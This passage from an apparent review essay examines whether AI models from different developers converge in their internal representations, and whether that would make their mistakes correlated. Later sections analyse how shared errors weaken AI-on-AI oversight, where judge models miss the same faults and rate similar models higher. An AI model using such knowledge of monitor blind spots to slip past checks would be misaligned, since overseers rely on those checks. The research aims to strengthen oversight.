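The remaining difference may have little to do with meaning. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that one direction dominates the variation in transformers, while state-space models spread it much more evenly, but the dominant direction did not carry more information about concepts. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) separated the representations of Mamba and a transformer, Pythia, into individual features, and found a close counterpart in Pythia for 99.98% of Mamba's features. The standard versions of these two models learned from the same text, so the result is better evidence about the effect of architecture than about models from labs with different data.

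CKA can exaggerate the importance of architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared three models that read only from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. In the middle layers, CKA was higher among the three left-to-right models than between any of them and FLAN-T5, but the nearest-neighbour score showed no clear separation. For one pair, CKA was about 0.81 when both networks were untrained and about 0.01 after training, probably because a few extremely large outputs in the trained networks dominated the calculation.

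*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) also found higher CKA between untrained language models (0.86) than between trained ones (0.61). Shuffling can't correct for this, because untrained networks still respond to the words they are given, so their outputs correspond when they read the same text. Evidence that training makes models more alike therefore needs an untrained comparison as well as a shuffled one.

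Researchers also disagree about which layers differ most between language models. Usama and Chang report an average CKA similarity of 0.875 in earlier layers and 0.274 in later ones, across pairs drawn from 14 models. Gabriel and colleagues found that similarity was lowest in the middle layers and rose again in the final layer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes the same U-shaped pattern in models with different training data. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Usama and Chang used the representation of the last token, which a model uses to predict the next word, while Gabriel and colleagues averaged representations over the whole text.

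### What training changes

Overlap in training data could also make rival companies' models alike. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) tested this by training pairs of networks on datasets with controlled overlap. In nearly all cases, including small language models, pairs that shared more data had more similar representations.

They then isolated the effect of the task by training two image networks on the same pictures with different labels. For example, one might learn to name the shape in each picture and the other the digit. The networks' representations were more similar when the labels had more in common. This supports the argument of Huh and colleagues that shared tasks make representations converge. But because shared data also increases similarity, similar representations in commercial models are not, by themselves,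 evidence of a common model of reality.

Companies also train their language models further after the main run, for instance to follow instructions. *PRISM* (2026) measured how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, changed three models. An earlier stage of additional training had effects that varied from model to model, but CKA between the versions before and after reinforcement learning was above 0.998 at every layer. Reinforcement learning may still have changed directions with little variance, to which CKA is insensitive.

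The models in that test were also reading text that others had written. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned model represents such text much as its original version does. When the tuned model reads its own output, the overall shape of its representations mostly stays the same, but the directions that encode features such as how surprising the previous token was no longer line up with the original's. CKA ignores rotation, so it would largely miss this change. Comparisons on fixed texts may therefore miss differences that appear when models generate text.

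### What a representation is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if two networks arranged every input in exactly the same way, this would not show what their representations are about. They draw on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and be mistaken about the horse, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light" and be correct both times. The correlation between the state and its causes can't determine which it represents. A second network with the same correlations doesn't help, because the same question arises for it.

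One family of answers, teleosemantics, says that what a state represents depends on its function. In the classical version, that function comes from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and successful use can also create functions. To know what a state in a network represents, one would then have to find out how later parts of the network use it and how that use contributes to success or failure.

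This objection is stronger against the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality than against the more modest claim that they learn similar statistics. Some experiments also go beyond comparing structure. In Plato's Key, for example, one model's later layers could use a representation converted from another model. This is closer to the evidence Landau and Keren ask for, though only for simple facts.

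Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models of different modalities share a structure but explain it differently. People wrote the texts, took the photographs and chose what to record, under the particular conditions of life on Earth. Networks trained on this material could converge on a human way of dividing up the world. The universal dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found do predict human judgments of similarity better than the model-specific ones. They also better predict activity in the visual cortex of macaques, which suggests that language and culture are not the whole explanation. But macaques have visual systems much like ours, and the test images showed objects that people have names for, so the result can't separate the structure of the world from the way primates see it.

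## Would shared representations mean shared mistakes?

Developers often use one language model to check another's work, for example by having it review code or grade answers. If different companies' models are alike, choosing a checker from another company may not provide an independent check, because the checker could overlook the same faults as the model it is checking.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). More generally, if each checker misses a share p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

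p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second checker then catches only 45% of the faults the first one missed, instead of 90%.

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models make on the same inputs more often than their separate error rates would predict. Similar representations could cause correlated errors, but the two are less closely connected than they seem.

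### From representations to mistakes

Shared representations sometimes guarantee a shared blind spot. Suppose an image network gives exactly the same vector to a healthy X-ray and to one with a hairline fracture. If the later layers work only from that vector, they can't tell the two X-rays apart. If another company's network also maps both X-rays to one vector, it has the same blind spot, and so does any checker that relies only on either network's representation.

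Even if both networks distinguish the X-rays, their later layers can use that difference in different ways. Suppose two networks represent six scans by the numbers 1 to 6, and scans 4, 5 and 6 show a fracture. The representations are identical, so CKA and the other scores are at their maximum. But if one network reports a fracture for anything above 2.5 and the other for anything above 4.5, they have no mistakes in common, because the first raises a false alarm on scan 3 and the second misses scan 4.

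Models can also give the same answers for different reasons. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained image networks on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. One network learned to use the background colour and another the digit itself. Both were over 98% accurate on pictures in which each digit always had its own background colour, so those pictures could hardly distinguish the two networks. But if zeros normally had a red background, the networks would disagree about a 7 on red, which the first would classify as a 0.

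Smith and colleagues then stitched the early layers of the colour network to the late layers of the digit network. The combination was more accurate than the digit network alone, regardless of which layer they stitched at. Even clusters of random noise worked in place of the first network's representation. So a successful stitch is poor evidence that two networks rely on the same information. A follow-up, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argues that ordinary stitching doesn't account for which differences between inputs each network ignores. These differences determine whether two networks have the same blind spots.

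*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a purer example. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary training by gradient descent. The networks gave the same output for every pixel, but their neurons built up the picture in very different ways. This proves that networks can behave identically without having similar internals. It is weaker evidence about commercial language models, which all come from broadly similar training.

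### A shared world or shared data

If models converge because they capture the same world, they should agree mostly where they are right. Most questions have one correct answer and many wrong ones, so models have less room to differ as they improve. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to hallucinate less if their training data are diverse and capture enough of the world. They also expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but still to have them. Even on this view, models trained on the same biased data would share its bias.

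If models are alike because they learned from the same web pages, they should also share the errors on those pages. Li and colleagues point out that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, an archive of the web. A misconception widespread online would reach all of them.

Models trained on separate data could help distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues trained networks on separate examples, but their results can't do this because the examples came from the same collection, which probably had the same gaps throughout. They also compared the networks' representations, not their mistakes. A better test would be to train models on sources with different misconceptions, then check whether they still agreed on true answers but made different mistakes. No published study appears to have done this with language models.

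The existing evidence is indirect. Usama and Chang gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Average CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. The shared-world explanation predicts the reverse. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, possibly because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. However, the hard and easy problems were different texts, and untrained networks also had high CKA, so the difference may partly reflect the problems' wording.

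Obscure subjects, which the web covers thinly, are a natural place to look for errors that come from shared data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. If their errors were independent, the models would have to be wrong about 49% of the time on average to produce that many, which is hardly better than guessing. Shared sources are a plausible cause, but the count alone can't rule out hard questions or mistakes in the reference database.

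### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct measurement of shared mistakes. It uses two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first collection and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

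After allowing for accuracy and other factors, having the same developer raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only 6.6 percentage points in the first collection and 2.2 in the second. Switching to another company's model therefore removes just a small part of the agreement. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even if they had different developers and designs.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key rather than shared misconceptions. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, and these questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve. Models may also agree because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But whatever the reason, two models that choose the same wrong answer can't correct each other.

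In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and corrected for wrong answers that many models tend to choose. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They compared this with the rate expected from the two models' error rates and from how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answer to that question. The excess averaged about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This probably understates the problem for oversight, because the correction counts a wrong answer that all 38 models choose as part of the chance level.

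*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) comes closest to a rebuttal. If several questions require the same knowledge, a model should tend to get them all right or all wrong. Across 24 models, after accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern of this kind was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. The remainder was barely significant, and Ali linked it to that same model and to two pairs of near-duplicates. This is evidence against models falling into groups with distinct gaps in their knowledge. All the models could still share some gaps, because a question that every model gets wrong can't reveal differences between them.

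*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations for models acting as judges, which can be used in the formula above. The correlation averaged 0.24 between different models, and 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of one model trained from different random seeds. If each judge missed 10% of faults, two different models would both miss about 3.2%, and the two copies would both miss 4.2% to 4.5%. A different model is the better second judge, but the pair would still miss about three times as many faults as two independent judges, which would both miss 1%.

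*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models used as reviewers. Separate sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while different models shared 37–46%. The gap may partly reflect differences in how many problems each model reports, but it suggests that a second model notices some problems that a second session of the first would miss.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher error correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, when it compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But the error in a forecast depends on the event as well as on the forecaster. Two people who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors on each question would be identical. The high figures are therefore weak evidence of shared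 misconceptions.

### When one model grades another

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what similarity between models does to their judgments of each other. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers devised a chance-adjusted score, CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

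The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the incorrect options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time by chance, with 64% from both being right and 1.3% from both choosing the same wrong answer. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a near tie from a confident disagreement.

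Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, by calculating CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test, 51% against 41%.

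Kim and colleagues describe how shared errors can distort grades when one model judges another. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as right. In their tests, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as wrong.

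Models' mistakes may become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Tieman and Markou object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so two models can score higher by getting the same questions right. But Kim and colleagues found the same trend using only questions that both models got wrong.

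These experiments don't show that similarity causes biased grading. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that to test this, someone would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. They also measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to how models share errors in long pieces of writing or code.

### Comparing representations and behaviour in the same models

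None of these error measurements shows whether models that make the same mistakes also have similar representations. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations might explain their results, but did not test this. A direct test would compare many pairs of language models from different developers to see whether pairs with more similar representations also share more errors. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

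Usama and Chang recorded both representations and answers, but they mainly compared groups of problems rather than pairs of models. Average CKA was 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. It was 0.959 where both were wrong and 0.897 where both were right. Similar representations therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether two models will agree. However, CKA tends to rise when it is calculated from fewer inputs, and the groups contained different numbers of problems, so small differences between the averages mean little.

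Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, measured representational similarity (CKA) for 276 pairings of 23 openly available language models, then had the models play games together. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. According to a statistical model fitted to the results, the most similar pairs made 66% more correct guesses than the least similar. In creative tasks, more similar pairs produced less novel work. These links held after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance. But the 276 pairings included each model with itself, and success in a guessing game doesn't show that two models share factual errors.

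*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that pairs of image models with higher CKA agreed more often on which of three pictures was the odd one out. That link is almost automatic, because each model's choice is computed directly from the similarities within its representation. A benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues includes a test of whether similarity scores track differences in individual predictions, but the models in each comparison differ only in their training seeds.

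The most widely used commercial models are closed, so outsiders can't inspect their internals. They can only use the models' outputs as evidence that the models represent the world alike, and the skull networks are an example of why this is risky. Outputs can still help in choosing one model to check another's work. Tieman and Markou compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended questions, because texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they found that pairs with more distinct patterns made fewer of the same mistakes on other tasks. The link was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, but its direction was the same on all ten benchmarks.

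### Trask's argument about AI safety

Trask, writing in a personal capacity in November 2026, argues that convergence is good news for AI safety. He thinks AI improves by gathering concepts that already exist in the world, as an oil rig extracts oil. If so, an AI that improves itself will eventually run out of new concepts, so its intelligence can't grow without limit. He also thinks that if researchers can find a concept in one network and move it to another, they can probably learn to isolate and remove dangerous abilities.

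The strongest reply is that models are converging, but it doesn't follow that they will be safe. A limit on intelligence could still be far above human ability, and an AI could become dangerous long before reaching it. Two systems with the same concepts can also differ in their speed, their goals and how they combine information. No measurement supports Trask's suggestion that 99.99% of training merely rediscovers existing concepts. *Back into Plato's Cave* found only coarse agreement between text and image models, which counts against his claim that networks learn the same neurons from text as from images.

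His point about removing dangerous abilities has more support, since Plato's Key did move simple facts between models. But moving a known fact is much easier than finding everything that contributes to an ability such as designing a weapon, and some of that knowledge also has harmless uses. If models do share most of their concepts, a fault that researchers find in one is worth looking for in the others. A fault nobody has found would also be more likely to exist in the model meant to catch it.
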